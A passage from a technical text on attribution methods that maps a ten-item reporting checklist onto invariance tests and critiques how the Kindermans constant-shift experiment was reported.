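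Sarpong and Commey propose a general ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution scores, so the right-hand column applies each item to an invariance test.

| Item | In an invariance test |
|---|---|
| R1. Model and output | Both models, how the tester built the second, and whether the scores explain a logit, a probability or something else |
| R2. Features and display | What counts as a feature, and any absolute values, scaling or grouping applied before the comparison |
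| R3. Baseline | Its value for each model |
| R4. Missing features | What replaces them in each model |
| R5. Path or sampling | The path and number of steps, or the way of choosing sets of features |
| R6. Axioms | Which invariances the method should satisfy, and for which transformations |
| R7. Approximation | Sample sizes, random seeds and the variation between repeated runs |
| R8. Sanity checks | The result of a random-weight or shuffled-label test |
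| R9. Faithfulness and stability | At least one measure of each |
| R10. Known failure modes | Those that apply here, such as linked features |

The checklist has no separate item for invariance tests; the closest is R6. A study that runs an invariance test should also report the largest difference it measured between the two models' outputs, the inputs it used to measure that difference, and whether the models agree everywhere or only on the data. It should include the size of the change in the raw scores and, after a failure, the check at which the diagnosis ended.

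The original constant-shift experiment only partly meets this standard, because Kindermans and colleagues report matching accuracies instead of output differences and don't say how they obtained PatternAttribution's patterns for the shifted network.
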